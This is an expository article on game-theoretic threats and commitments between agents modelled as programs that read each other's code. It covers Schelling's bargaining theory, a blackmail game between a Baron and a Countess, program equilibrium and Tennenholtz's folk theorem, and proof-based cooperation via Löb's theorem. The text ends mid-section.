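# Commitment and threats between agents modelled as programs

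## Threats, commitments and agents as programs

In game theory, a threat is a commitment by one party (the threatener) to harm another (the target) unless the target complies with a demand, where carrying out the harm would also leave the threatener worse off. Examples include blackmail and many strikes, price wars and doctrines of nuclear retaliation. The target has little reason to comply if it expects the threatener to back down, and the threatener has little reason to make the threat if it expects the target to refuse. When the parties are people, they base these expectations on reputation, contracts and a good deal of guesswork.

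Since the 1980s, theorists have also studied a simpler case, in which each party is a computer program that can read the other's code before acting. A program follows its code even when doing so leaves it worse off, so a threat written into it should be perfectly believable. But so should a written-in refusal to give in to threats, and the two cannot both succeed.

### Games, best responses and backward induction

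In game theory, a game consists of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff for each player at every combination of actions. A payoff is a number measuring how much the player values the outcome, counting everything the player cares about, such as money, embarrassment and spite. A strategy specifies an action for every situation the player might face. It is a best response to the other player's strategy if no alternative would give a higher payoff against that strategy. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other. *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson, 2009) gives the usual reason for caring about equilibria, that rational players can all believe a prediction of their own play and then fulfil it only if the prediction is an equilibrium. Many games have several equilibria, and in those games the definition alone does not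 determine what will happen.

When players move in turn, a game can also be analysed by backward induction. One works out what the last player would do in each situation that could arise, then steps back to the previous move, taking those answers as known. This can rule out some Nash equilibria, because a Nash equilibrium compares whole plans and, as the textbook chapter *Extensive Games with Perfect Information* points out, a model in which players simply choose plans does not let them revise those plans as events unfold. Such a model assumes commitment from the start, and the analysis of a threat depends on whether that assumption is justified.

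### The Baron and the Countess

A small example is enough to show this. Armstrong (2010), in *The Blackmail Equation*, wrote up for the discussion site LessWrong a model that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on decision theory and AI, had presented at a workshop. Baron Chastity and the Countess of Rectitude have had an affair. The Countess can pay the Baron 10 units or not. The Baron sees what she has done and then either reveals the affair or stays silent. Revelation costs each of them 100. With the Baron's payoff written first, the outcomes are:

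| | Baron stays silent | Baron reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Countess pays | (10, −10) | (−90, −110) |
| Countess does not pay | (0, 0) | (−100, −100) |

Under backward induction, the blackmail fails. If the Countess has paid, the Baron gets 10 from silence and −90 from revelation. If she has not paid, he gets 0 from silence and −100 from revelation. He therefore stays silent in both cases. The Countess can work this out, and since paying would leave her with −10 and not paying with 0, she doesn't pay. The outcome is (0, 0). The Baron may say beforehand that he will reveal everything, but she knows that he would lose 100 by doing so and gain nothing.

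Things change if the Baron can bind himself to a rule of response. Armstrong calls such a rule a tactic, and since there are two things the Countess might do and two ways to react to each, there are four of them:

| Baron's tactic | If she pays | If she does not pay | Countess's best response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | silent | reveal | pay | (10, −10) |
| Not-a-word | silent | silent | do not pay | (0, 0) |
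| Anti-blackmail | reveal | silent | do not pay | (0, 0) |
| Blabbermouth | reveal | reveal | do not pay | (−100, −100) |

To choose a tactic, the Baron in Armstrong's post assumes for each one that the Countess knows he has adopted it and makes her best response. Only the blackmail tactic gives him a payoff above 0, so he adopts it. The Countess pays, and he never has to reveal anything.

Three pairs of strategies in this game are Nash equilibria: blackmail with paying, not-a-word with not paying, and anti-blackmail with not paying. Nash equilibrium alone therefore allows either outcome, whether the Countess pays or not. Only not-a-word survives backward induction, because the other two tactics each include a revelation that the Baron would not want to make when the time came. *Backward Induction and Subgame Perfection*, a set of lecture notes from Ohio State University, describes the general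 pattern, in which a plan can be a best response to what the other player does and still include steps that its owner would rather not carry out.

The blabbermouth row contains the same punishment as the blackmail row but yields nothing, because a threat to reveal after a refusal is useless without an assurance of silence after payment. If the Baron reveals with probability *p* when the Countess refuses and *q* when she pays, refusing gives her −100*p* on average and paying gives her −10 − 100*q*. Paying is therefore better for her only when *p* exceeds *q* by more than 0.1. In this example, the Baron already prefers silence once he has been paid, so *q* is zero and he needs no further commitment to assure her of it. Paying is then the better choice if the chance of revelation after a refusal is more than 10 per cent.

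The Baron needs much more confidence than the Countess does. If he has bound himself to the blackmail tactic and she refuses with probability *r*, his expected payoff is 10(1 − *r*) − 100*r* = 10 − 110*r*. This beats the 0 he would get by keeping quiet only if *r* is below 1/11, so he needs to be at least about 91% confident that she will pay. Paying is worthwhile for her if she thinks the chance of revelation is just over 10%. The thresholds differ so much because the demand is small compared with the damage.

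### Binding oneself

The idea that being able to bind oneself can give one power over others goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) considers how a buyer and seller settle on a price when both would accept any price within a range rather than walk away. Both know this, so at any price in the range, at least one of them could have been pushed further. Schelling argues that the outcome is often decided by one party voluntarily and irreversibly giving up freedom of choice.

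His example is a house worth $20,000 to its buyer. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. Any price above $16,000 now costs him more than $21,000, which is more than the house is worth to him, so his refusal to go higher is sincere. The seller can accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The bet makes the buyer worse off whenever he pays more than $16,000, but he gains from it because the seller can see that he has made it.

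An ordinary commitment like this fixes an action, whereas a threat, as Schelling (1960) describes it in *The Strategy of Conflict*, fixes a reaction by committing the threatener to how they will move second. The threatener would prefer not to carry out the threat if the occasion arose. Schelling suggests keeping the word "warning" for cases where someone points out what they would have reason to do anyway. A householder who tells a trespasser that she will call the police is warning him, since she would want to call them. A Baron who truly did not mind scandal would likewise be issuing a warning, and the Countess could believe him without asking whether he had committed himself.

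The house-buyer's device works for threats too. Schelling treats commitment as a penalty that one attaches to every course of action except the chosen one, and the penalty has to be large enough. If the Baron signs a bond that he forfeits by staying silent after a refusal, silence gives him 0 minus the bond and revelation gives him −100, so he would prefer revelation if the bond were above 100. With a bond of 90 he would forfeit it and keep quiet, and the Countess, knowing this, would not pay him. Schelling noticed a weakness in such arrangements when discussing the house. The seller can look for the third party and offer a modest sum for releasing the buyer from the bet. The Countess could do the same with whoever holds the Baron's bond.

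The Countess compares −10 with whatever she would suffer from revelation. Once she accepts that the Baron is bound, what he would suffer does not affect her decision. This counts against the common intuition that a threat is plausible only if it would hurt the target more than the threatener, a position Schelling attributes to the game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa and rejects. The size of a threat also does the threatener no harm if the threat succeeds, because nobody then carries it out. Armstrong illustrates this by having the Baron also threaten to burn his own palace. This counts against another common intuition, that a threat can be out of proportion. Schelling agrees that a threat can be too large only where its size makes it hard to believe. This is right for players who never err, but I would not rely on it much beyond that case, and Schelling himself later considers players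 who make mistakes. If the Baron would lose 1,000 instead of 100 by carrying out his threat, threatening would benefit him only if the Countess refused no more than about one time in a hundred.

Schelling lists several ways a target can defend itself against a threat. It can do the forbidden thing before anyone threatens it, make itself impossible to reach, or commit to refusing. A threat against a target that has already committed can only bring on the damage it was supposed to make unnecessary. Disbelief or obstinacy helps the target only if the threatener learns of it before binding himself.

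### Four outcomes and three puzzles

Everything now depends on who can commit, and on who knows about it:

| Who commits | What happens | (Baron, Countess) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | She does not pay and he stays silent | (0, 0) |
| The Baron, before she chooses | She pays and he stays silent | (10, −10) |
| The Countess, to refuse, before he commits | He sees that a threat would fail and stays silent | (0, 0) |
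| Both, neither seeing the other's commitment | She does not pay and he reveals | (−100, −100) |

The first puzzle is why anyone should believe a threat that would leave the threatener worse off if carried out. If the Countess refuses, the Baron gains nothing by revealing, and she knows his payoffs as well as he does. Commitment solves this only if something actually binds him to the tactic and she can tell that it does.

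The Countess's best choice seems to depend on when she makes it, even though her preferences stay the same. If the Baron will find out her plan before he decides whether to bind himself, a plan to refuse leaves her with 0 and a plan to pay leaves her with −10, so it seems best to be someone who refuses. Once he has bound himself, paying leaves her with −10 and refusing leaves her with −100, so it seems best to pay.

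A remaining question is what happens when both sides can commit. Schelling imagines bargainers who deal by letter, where a signed offer binds the sender at once but reaches the other party only later. If their letters cross, both are stuck with incompatible positions. The chance that the other has already signed therefore gives each bargainer a reason to hold back. A party known to be out of reach has an advantage, because no letter can arrive in time to stop that party from signing.

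### An agent as a program

Schelling wrote in 1956 that people and nations have no simple, universal way to make commitments of this kind. To isolate the logic, he imagined a society in which the words "cross my heart" are absolutely binding. Programs that can read each other can make commitments that are almost as binding.

A program is a text, its source code, that specifies step by step how to turn an input into an output. It halts if it reaches an output after finitely many steps. Some programs never do: two programs that each begin by running the other in full will go on forever. In a program game, each player submits a program, each program receives the other's source code as its input, and the outputs are actions in an ordinary game, the base game. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, writes player *i*'s payoff as

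*u*ᵢ(prog₁(prog₂), prog₂(prog₁)),

where prog₁(prog₂) is the output of the first program when it receives the second as input. To make sure that this is always defined, he assumes that the programs halt or that a failure to halt counts as some default action.

For the Baron and the Countess, the base game can be the first table above, with "pay" and "do not pay" as her program's possible outputs and "silent" and "reveal" as his. His program no longer needs to wait and watch her move, because the condition is written into its code. It determines what the Countess's program outputs when given his program as input, then outputs "silent" if the answer is "pay" and "reveal" otherwise. Determining that output is a separate and serious problem, since the Countess's program may be trying to determine something about his.

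The phrase "this program" in that instruction requires a program to refer to its own source code, but a text that contained a full copy of itself would have to be longer than itself. One solution is to give each program its own source code along with its opponent's. Oesterheld assumes this for convenience, and notes that the same results hold without it, because a program can reproduce its own text. Programmers call a program that does this a quine. An English instruction can also reproduce itself: write the following phrase, then write it again in quotation marks, "write the following phrase, then write it again in quotation marks". Anyone who follows it writes out the instruction itself. The quoted part serves both as the text to copy and as a description of what to do with the copy. A program built the same way can reconstruct its full source code, and then compare it with another program's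 code or reason about what it will output.

### Submitting a program and being one

Theorists use programs in two ways that are easy to confuse. In a program game, an outside player chooses which program to submit. The player has the payoffs and does the optimising, and the program is the player's instrument, like sealed instructions to an agent. Theorists ask whether the player could have gained by submitting a different program. The program need not reason. A single line that always outputs "do not pay" is a valid submission.

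In the other use, the program is itself the agent. It represents the payoffs and has a procedure for working out which output would yield the best payoff. No one outside the program chooses among alternatives, and the question is what the procedure should be. Armstrong's post uses programs this way, giving code for a Baron and a Countess who each calculate a decision.

Some arguments about commitment confuse the player who submits a program with the program itself. In the comments under Armstrong's post, one reader held that whoever precommits first wins. Another replied that there is no "first", because an agent's source code already settles how it will respond to everything. The first reader has a point about outside players, since it matters a great deal whether the Countess's owner submits her program before or after seeing the Baron's. The second reader is right about a program already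 running. Its response to the Baron was implicit in its code all along, though it may still have to compute that response.

A program that reasons about its own output needs a rule for comparing its options. Standard decision theory ranks acts by expected utility, the average utility of an act's possible outcomes, weighted by how probable each outcome is if one performs the act. Philosophers disagree about how to interpret that probability. Evidential decision theory uses the probability of each outcome conditional on the act, so an act scores well when learning that one had performed it would be good news. Causal decision theory counts only what the act would cause and ignores outcomes that merely tend to accompany it.

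The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent may take either a closed box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted the agent would take both. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, the evidential calculation gives $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. The causal calculation favours taking both at any level of accuracy, since the prediction has already been made and the second box adds $1,000 either way. Such cases are less exotic when the agents are programs, because an agent that can read another's source code is a predictor. Two copies of one deterministic program will also produce the same output when given the same input, although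 neither affects the other.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that defenders of the theory can grant that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box, because the predictor will respond to the disposition, and still maintain that taking one box is irrational when the time comes. The Countess might say the same of a disposition to refuse blackmail. A person can act against such a disposition, as people do when they break a resolution. It is less clear that a program can, because its code is the disposition and also produces the act.

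## Program equilibrium: giving in and refusing can both be stable

Readable code makes threats and refusals equally credible, so it does not determine which will succeed. The Baron and the Countess can have a stable pair of programs in which she pays, or one in which she refuses and he keeps quiet.

### Choosing a program instead of an action

In a program game, players 1 and 2 submit programs *p*₁ and *p*₂ without seeing each other's choice, and player *i*'s payoff is *u*ᵢ(*p*₁(*p*₂), *p*₂(*p*₁)). A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player gains by submitting a different one. For player 1, this means that

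*u*₁(*p*₁(*p*₂), *p*₂(*p*₁)) ≥ *u*₁(*p*₁′(*p*₂), *p*₂(*p*₁′))

for every program *p*₁′ that player 1 could have submitted instead. The same condition, with the roles exchanged, holds for player 2.

This is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which the moves are programs. It differs from a Nash equilibrium of the base game in the last term, *p*₂(*p*₁′). In an ordinary game, a player considering a different action takes the other player's action as given. Here player 1 takes the other player's *program* as given, but that program reads whatever player 1 submits, so its output may change. Each player can therefore attach consequences to the other's choice, even though they submit simultaneously and play only once.

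*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) traces the idea to the economist Preston McAfee in 1984 and to J. V. Howard in 1988. Both described algorithms that cooperate with copies of themselves and never cooperate with an opponent that defects. Howard wrote one in BASIC. According to *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2013), it printed "Same Program" when given a copy of itself and "Different Program" otherwise. The economist Ariel Rubinstein published a general theorem about such games in a 1998 book, and *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) gave the formulation that most later work starts from. Tennenholtz was thinking of software agents that act for their users, such as the simple programs that bid in eBay auctions. He built on John von Neumann's observation that a computer program is both a set of instructions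 to follow and a file to read.

### Cooperation between exact copies

The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. Whatever the other player does, a player gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation.

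Now let the players submit programs, and suppose that both submit this one:

*If the other program's text is identical to mine, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. A player who submits anything else gets at most 1, because the other player's program then defects. This applies to a cleverer program, a program that always cooperates and even a copy with one extra space. Mutual cooperation is therefore a program equilibrium of a game played once. Mutual defection is one too, since two programs that always defect are best responses to each other.

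The extra space shows a weakness that Howard had already noticed, which is that comparing texts is a very strict test. Cooper and colleagues observe that two communities which wrote slightly different versions of the same program would defect against each other. It would be better to test whether the other program behaves the same way, but van der Hoek and colleagues note that no procedure can decide this for every pair of programs. Later authors have instead designed programs that prove things about each other's output or run each other's code. Comparing texts is still enough to determine which outcomes are stable.

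### Tennenholtz's folk theorem

The same construction works far beyond the Prisoner's Dilemma. Call a pair of payoffs feasible if the players can reach it on average when each randomises independently over actions. Call it individually rational if each player gets at least their minimax payoff, the lowest payoff to which the other player can hold them when they respond as well as they can. In symbols, player 1's minimax payoff is

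*v*₁ = min over *σ*₂ of max over *a*₁ of *u*₁(*a*₁, *σ*₂),

where *σ*₂ ranges over player 2's ways of randomising and *a*₁ over player 1's actions. Tennenholtz proved that every feasible and individually rational pair of payoffs is the result of some program equilibrium. Game theorists call this kind of result a folk theorem, after a similar one for games that the same players repeat indefinitely.

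The proof takes any such pair of payoffs as the target. Both players submit the same text, which contains the strategy each player should use to reach the target, the strategy each should use to hold the other to their minimax payoff, and a line that identifies which player the program is acting for. Each program compares the two texts and plays its target strategy if they match and its punishing strategy if they don't. If both players submit this text, they get the target payoffs. If one submits something else, the other's program holds them to at most their minimax payoff. The target gives them at least that much, so they gain nothing by deviating.

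Tennenholtz calls the minimax payoff the "threat point", and every equilibrium built this way does rest on a punishment that the code carries out only if a player deviates. Whether that punishment is a threat in the full sense depends on the game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the punishment is to defect, which the punisher would prefer to do anyway. The program gives up payoff only when it cooperates with a copy of itself. In other games, punishing hurts the punisher as well, but the proof still holds because players cannot reconsider once they have submitted their programs.

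### The Baron's program and the Countess's

In the base game, revelation costs each of them 100 and payment moves 10 from the Countess to the Baron, so he is always better off silent and she is always better off not paying. Refusal with silence is therefore the only Nash equilibrium. (The payment equilibrium in Armstrong's version relied on a tactic that responds to her move. The base game here contains only the bare actions, and the tactics return as programs.)

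The worst the Countess can do to the Baron is refuse to pay. His best response then gives him 0, so his minimax payoff is 0. The worst he can do to her is reveal the affair. Her best response is then not to pay, so her minimax payoff is −100.

If she pays with probability *x* and he reveals with probability *y*, his average payoff is 10*x* − 100*y* and hers is −10*x* − 100*y*. His payoff is at least 0 only if *y* is no more than a tenth of *x*. Her payoff is then at least −20, so the requirement that she get at least −100 rules out nothing further. The equilibrium payoffs fill a triangle with these corners:

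| What the programs do | (Baron, Countess) |
|---|---|
| She never pays and he never reveals | (0, 0) |
| She always pays and he never reveals | (10, −10) |
| She always pays and he reveals one time in ten anyway | (0, −20) |

Nothing outside the triangle can be an equilibrium. The Baron can guarantee himself at least 0 by submitting a program that stays silent, and the Countess can guarantee herself at least −100 by submitting one that refuses.

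The third corner is stable because neither player can gain by switching programs alone, though it looks absurd for the Baron to harm both of them after she has paid. If he submitted a program that stayed silent, her program would detect the different text and refuse, so he would still get 0. If she submitted a different program, his would reveal for certain.

To sustain payment without any revelation, the players can submit these two programs:

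- **Baron:** *If the other program is the Countess's program below, output "silent". Otherwise, output "reveal".*
- **Countess:** *If the other program is the Baron's program above, output "pay". Otherwise, output "do not pay".*

Each program refers to the other, which seems circular. Tennenholtz's construction avoids this by having both players submit the same text, which contains both instructions and a line that selects the right one for each player.

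Refusal needs much less. The Baron submits a program that always outputs "silent", the Countess submits one that always outputs "do not pay", and neither program reads anything. The next table covers every deviation from either pair that changes what the deviator's program does or what it meets:

| Pair | Deviator | Deviator's output | Other program's output | Payoff from deviating | Payoff from staying |
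|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Countess | do not pay | reveal | −100 | −10 |
| Payment | Countess | pay | reveal | −110 | −10 |
| Payment | Baron | silent | do not pay | 0 | 10 |
| Payment | Baron | reveal | do not pay | −100 | 10 |
| Refusal | Countess | pay | silent | −10 | 0 |
| Refusal | Baron | reveal | do not pay | −100 | 0 |

Neither player can gain by deviating from either pair, so both pairs are program equilibria. As before, how much the Baron would lose from revelation makes no difference once he is bound. The size of the demand hardly matters either, because the Countess would still lose by deviating even if he asked for 99.

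In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player's minimax payoff is 1, the same as their payoff from mutual defection, so every equilibrium that the theorem adds leaves both players at least as well off as before. In the game between the Baron and the Countess, the Baron's minimax payoff also equals his payoff in the base game, but the Countess's is 100 lower than hers, and every equilibrium other than refusal with silence is worse for her. The theorem therefore allows extortion in this game, as well as cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) notes more generally that games between fully transparent players often have equilibria that are much worse for some or all of them than the Nash equilibria of the underlying game.

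### Lotteries, running time and contracts

Other theorists have changed Tennenholtz's rules in several ways, and extortion remains possible, so it does not seem to depend on his original version.

Tennenholtz's programs randomise independently, so they can't achieve some outcomes. Suppose two players can each fight or relinquish. If both fight, they get 2 each. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both relinquish, they get nothing. Tossing a coin to decide who fights would give each of them 5 on average. If they randomise independently, they can get at most 3⅛ each on average, by fighting with probability 5/8, because sometimes both fight and sometimes neither does.

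*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) closes this gap. Each player submits a device that contains a joint plan (a lottery over pairs of actions), a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If both devices contain the same plan, the fractional part of the sum of the two numbers determines which pair of actions they play. If the plans differ, both players use their fallback actions, which serve as the punishment. If one player picks a number uniformly at random, the fractional part is also uniform whatever number the other picks, so when both do this, neither can change the lottery's odds. With these devices, every individually rational payoff pair that a lottery over outcomes can produce can be reached in equilibrium.

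They also explain why a device should respond to the other device itself, not to the action that the other device selects. If two shops each advertise that they will undercut the other's price by $50, no pair of prices fits both advertisements. If each advertisement instead names a price for every advertisement the other shop might post, the two advertisements always determine both prices.

Coordinated lotteries add nothing to the Baron's triangle, since payment and revelation contribute to the payoffs separately and independent randomising already reaches every average. It matters more to him that the devices are voluntary. Either player may decline to use one and choose an action in the base game, and the other's device cannot see which action it is. Opting out does little to protect the Countess, because the Baron can commit to a device that responds by revealing, which leaves her with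 −100 at best.

Tennenholtz also allowed only programs without loops, so that they would always halt. Fortnow (2008), in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, lets players submit any program but reduces payoffs as running time increases. If a program takes *t* steps, its owner's payoff is multiplied by *δ*ᵗ, where *δ* is slightly below 1, and a program that never outputs an action earns 0. When Fortnow's equilibrium program is given an unexpected program, it runs that program and chooses the most damaging reply to its action. This can punish more harshly than Tennenholtz's program does, since it chooses its action after computing the deviator's. The same method produces a stable outcome even in a game with no Nash equilibrium, in which each player names an integer and the larger one wins $100. If one player deviates from an agreed tie, the other's program names a number one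 higher.

Fortnow's theorem requires payoffs that are never negative, because a player might otherwise prefer to stall. In the Baron's game, if a program that runs forever earns 0, the Countess would rather stall than pay 10. Adding 110 to the payoffs of every ordinary outcome removes this incentive without changing either player's preferences among those outcomes.

With that change, running time affects which programs are stable, which it doesn't under Tennenholtz's rules. Suppose the Countess submits a program that always pays, and the Baron submits one that stays silent only if it finds that exact program. If reading takes no time, this is an equilibrium, because 10 is the most he can get. If reading takes time, he does better with a one-line program that stays silent without reading hers, since she pays anyway. But then he isn't threatening her, so she does better by refusing. For payment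 to be stable, her program has to pay when it finds a threat and refuse when it doesn't, so that the Baron has a reason to threaten her.

Peters and Szentes (2012), in *Definable and Contractible Contracts*, replace programs with contracts that refer to one another. In one of their examples, a state exempts another state's residents from tax if that state has a "reciprocal agreement". It is difficult to define "reciprocal" without circularity. They write contracts in a formal language of arithmetic and assign each text a number, its Gödel code, so that a contract's terms can depend on the other contract's number.

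A contract can then refer to itself. We start with a template containing a blank, *x*: "Cooperate if the other contract's number is the number of the text you get by writing *x* into the blank in text number *x*. Otherwise, defect." We then fill the blank with the template's own number. The text described is now the completed contract, so the contract cooperates only with a copy of itself. This works much like the self-reproducing English instruction, with numbers in place of quotation marks.

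In the 2009 version of the article, Peters and Szentes point out that Tennenholtz's theorem leaves open whether some equilibrium could give a player less than their minimax payoff. Their own theorem rules this out, because a player can always offer a contract that leaves every action open, then choose the best action after seeing what the other contract allows. Their contracts can also test whether another contract describes the same function in different words, which programs cannot do in general, but working out what a contract requires may be beyond any computer. When players have private information, such as how much a scandal would hurt the Baron, the range of stable outcomes is generally smaller than what a central authority could arrange.

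### Arriving at one equilibrium

These theorems deal thoroughly with credibility, but the players still have to arrive at the same equilibrium out of a triangle of them. If the Baron submits his program from the payment pair and the Countess submits hers from the refusal pair, the result is (−100, −100), even though each program is part of an equilibrium. Later proposals try to make such failures less harmful.

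Kalai and colleagues compare the problem to a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office full of contracts, where a sale goes through only if both sign the same one. They think a little non-binding talk beforehand would usually solve it. That is plausible for a sale, where both gain from signing any of the contracts. It is much less plausible for blackmail, because the Countess prefers the refusal equilibrium, the Baron prefers the payment equilibrium, and each can announce that they intend to play their favourite.

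Another approach is to give the programs less information about each other. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, each program observes only a number measuring how similar the two are. Under some conditions on that measure, the best equilibrium of certain symmetric games is unique and treats both players alike. The Baron's game is not symmetric, and it's hard to see what it would mean for his program to resemble hers.

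Fourny (2017), in *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, gets a single answer for asymmetric games by changing the definition of equilibrium. Fourny's players predict each other correctly in every possible case, so a player considering a different action doesn't hold the other's action fixed. The procedure deletes every outcome that gives a player less than they could guarantee themselves, then repeats this with the remaining outcomes until at most one is left. The Baron can guarantee himself 0 by staying silent, which deletes both outcomes with revelation. Among the other two, the Countess can guarantee herself 0 by refusing, which deletes payment and leaves refusal with silence. The Countess would like this answer, but it depends on both players reasoning in Fourny's way about the base game's actions. It doesn't protect her from a Baron who reasons differently and has already submitted the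 blackmail program.

Without some such assumption, the Baron still needs to be at least about 91% confident that the Countess will pay, but his doubt is now about which program she will submit rather than whether she will believe him. Her choice depends on what she expects from him. The definition of program equilibrium takes the other player's program as given, so it provides no basis for either expectation.

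## Predicting the other program by proof or simulation

Comparing texts is as fragile a basis for threats as it is for cooperation. If the Countess adds one space to her program from the payment pair, it still pays, but the Baron's program reveals. She gets −110 despite meeting the demand, and he gets −90. This models a threat poorly, because the Baron wants 10 units but his program accepts only one exact text.

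LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues point out in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* that exact matching also requires the players to coordinate before they exchange code. A program could include a list of acceptable texts, but its author would have to anticipate every one.

The Baron's program could instead try to prove what the Countess's program will output, or run her program to find out. Either method seems circular if her program does the same to his.

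### Cooperation from proofs

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, study a program they call FairBot:

*If there is a proof that the other program cooperates with me, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

The proofs are in Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Since numbers can encode programs, PA can express claims about what a program outputs. If everything PA proves is true, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

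Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, though this result is less obvious. Each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will, and neither has an instruction to go first, so one might expect both searches to fail. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports that all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he had seen try the puzzle without hints got it wrong at first, himself included. Barasz and colleagues credit the first proof that they cooperate to Vladimir Slepnev.

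The proof uses a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □*P* for "there is a proof of *P*" and ⊢ for "PA proves". One might expect PA to vouch for its own proofs by proving □*P* → *P* (if *P* is provable, then *P* is true) for every statement *P*. Löb showed that it can do this only for statements it can already prove:

If ⊢ □*P* → *P*, then ⊢ *P*.

To see why, we can use the blank-filling trick from Peters and Szentes's contracts to build a sentence *S* that amounts to "if *S* is provable, then *P*". We then assume that PA proves □*P* → *P*.

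1. If *S* is provable, then PA can also prove that *S* is provable, since checking a proof is mechanical. Putting these together gives a proof of *P*. So □*S* → □*P*, and PA can carry out this reasoning itself.
2. By assumption, □*P* → *P*. So PA proves □*S* → *P*.
3. But that is what *S* states, so PA has proved *S*.
4. Since *S* is provable, PA proves □*S*, and by step 2 it proves *P*.

For the two FairBots, let *A* be "the first cooperates with the second" and *B* be "the second cooperates with the first". Their code gives □*B* → *A* and □*A* → *B*. A proof of "*A* and *B*" would contain a proof of each, so □(*A* and *B*) → (*A* and *B*). By Löb's theorem, PA proves "*A* and *B*". Each program therefore finds a proof that the other cooperates, and cooperates.

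The argument doesn't produce mutual defection, though that outcome seems just as consistent. This is because FairBot defects when it finds no proof of cooperation, and its code doesn't use proofs of defection. The argument also uses only those two implications about the programs, so the programs can differ in text and programming language. Barasz and colleagues show that they can even use different formal systems, within limits.

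### Proofs of limited length

FairBot is not quite a program, because no procedure can determine for every statement whether a proof exists. Critch therefore limits the search to proofs of at most *k* characters. Write □ₖ*P* for "there is a proof of *P* with at most *k* characters", and let *P*(*k*) be a statement that depends on *k*. His bounded version of Löb's theorem is roughly:

If ⊢ for all *k*, □_f(k) *P*(*k*) → *P*(*k*), then for some number *K*, ⊢ for all *k* > *K*, *P*(*k*).

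Here *f* is any computable function that grows fast enough. Two FairBots with a limit of *k* therefore cooperate if *k* is large enough, and defect if *k* is too small for them to complete any proof. Critch extends this to pairs of programs with different code and different limits, as long as each program cooperates if it finds a proof that the other cooperates, and searches far enough given the length of the other's code.

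Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, compare two programs of this kind:

- **DUPOC** (defect unless proof of cooperation) cooperates if it finds a proof of at most *k* characters that the other program cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. It is FairBot with a limit.
- **CUPOD** (cooperate unless proof of defection) defects if it finds such a proof that the other program defects against it, and otherwise cooperates.

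CUPOD and DUPOC both go through all strings up to the length limit in alphabetical order and check whether each is a proof. The limit matters even against a very simple opponent, such as a program that always defects. With a limit of 10 characters, CUPOD cooperates with this program, because no proof that it defects is that short. With a limit of a billion characters, CUPOD finds a proof and defects. If the proof system is sound, DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, and CUPOD never defects against a cooperator.

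Two copies of CUPOD defect against each other once the limit on proof length is large enough, even though CUPOD sounds like the more generous program. A proof that they defect would make them defect, so by Löb's theorem, such a proof exists.

In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) solved an open problem by proving that DUPOC defects against CUPOD and CUPOD cooperates, whatever the limit on proof length. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout DUPOC's code turns it into CUPOD. The same swap turns any proof that CUPOD cooperates with DUPOC into an equally long proof that DUPOC defects against CUPOD, so the two programs' searches succeed or fail together. If both succeeded, CUPOD would defect even though DUPOC had proved that CUPOD would cooperate. A sound system can't prove a false statement, so both searches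 fail and each program falls back on its default. The statement each program tried to prove is therefore true, but has no proof within the limit.

This result depends on both programs having the same limit and on a proof system that Duclaux and colleagues built to treat the two actions symmetrically. In a less symmetric system, a proof about one action might be slightly longer than the matching proof about the other, and the argument would fail. They checked their results in Lean, a language for machine-checkable proofs. AI agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines, but Lean verifies each step, so a reader mainly has to trust the definitions.

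### Proof-based threats

These programs never mention payoffs, so the results carry over to the Baron and the Countess if we count payment as her way of cooperating and silence as his. A Baron who reveals unless he can prove that she pays is then a DUPOC. Call him strict. A lenient Baron, who reveals only if he can prove that she refuses, is a CUPOD. The Countess has the same two options. With equal and sufficiently large limits, in the system of Duclaux and colleagues, the outcomes are as follows, with the Baron's payoff first:

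| | Strict Baron: silent only if he can prove payment | Lenient Baron: reveals only if he can prove refusal |
|---|---|---|
| **Countess pays only if she can prove silence** | She pays, he stays silent (10, −10) | She refuses, he stays silent (0, 0) |
| **Countess refuses only if she can prove revelation** | She pays, he reveals (−90, −110) | She refuses, he reveals (−100, −100) |

All four outcomes of the base game appear, and what each program does when its search fails determines which one occurs. The top left pair is a program equilibrium, since the Countess would get −100 by refusing and the Baron can never get more than 10. The same reasoning that leads to cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma makes blackmail succeed here, and the blackmail no longer depends on an exact text.

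The lenient Baron has a real threat against a program that always refuses, because he can easily prove that it will refuse. He gets nothing from the Countess in the top row. She refuses him because her search fails, and he can't prove within his limit that it will.

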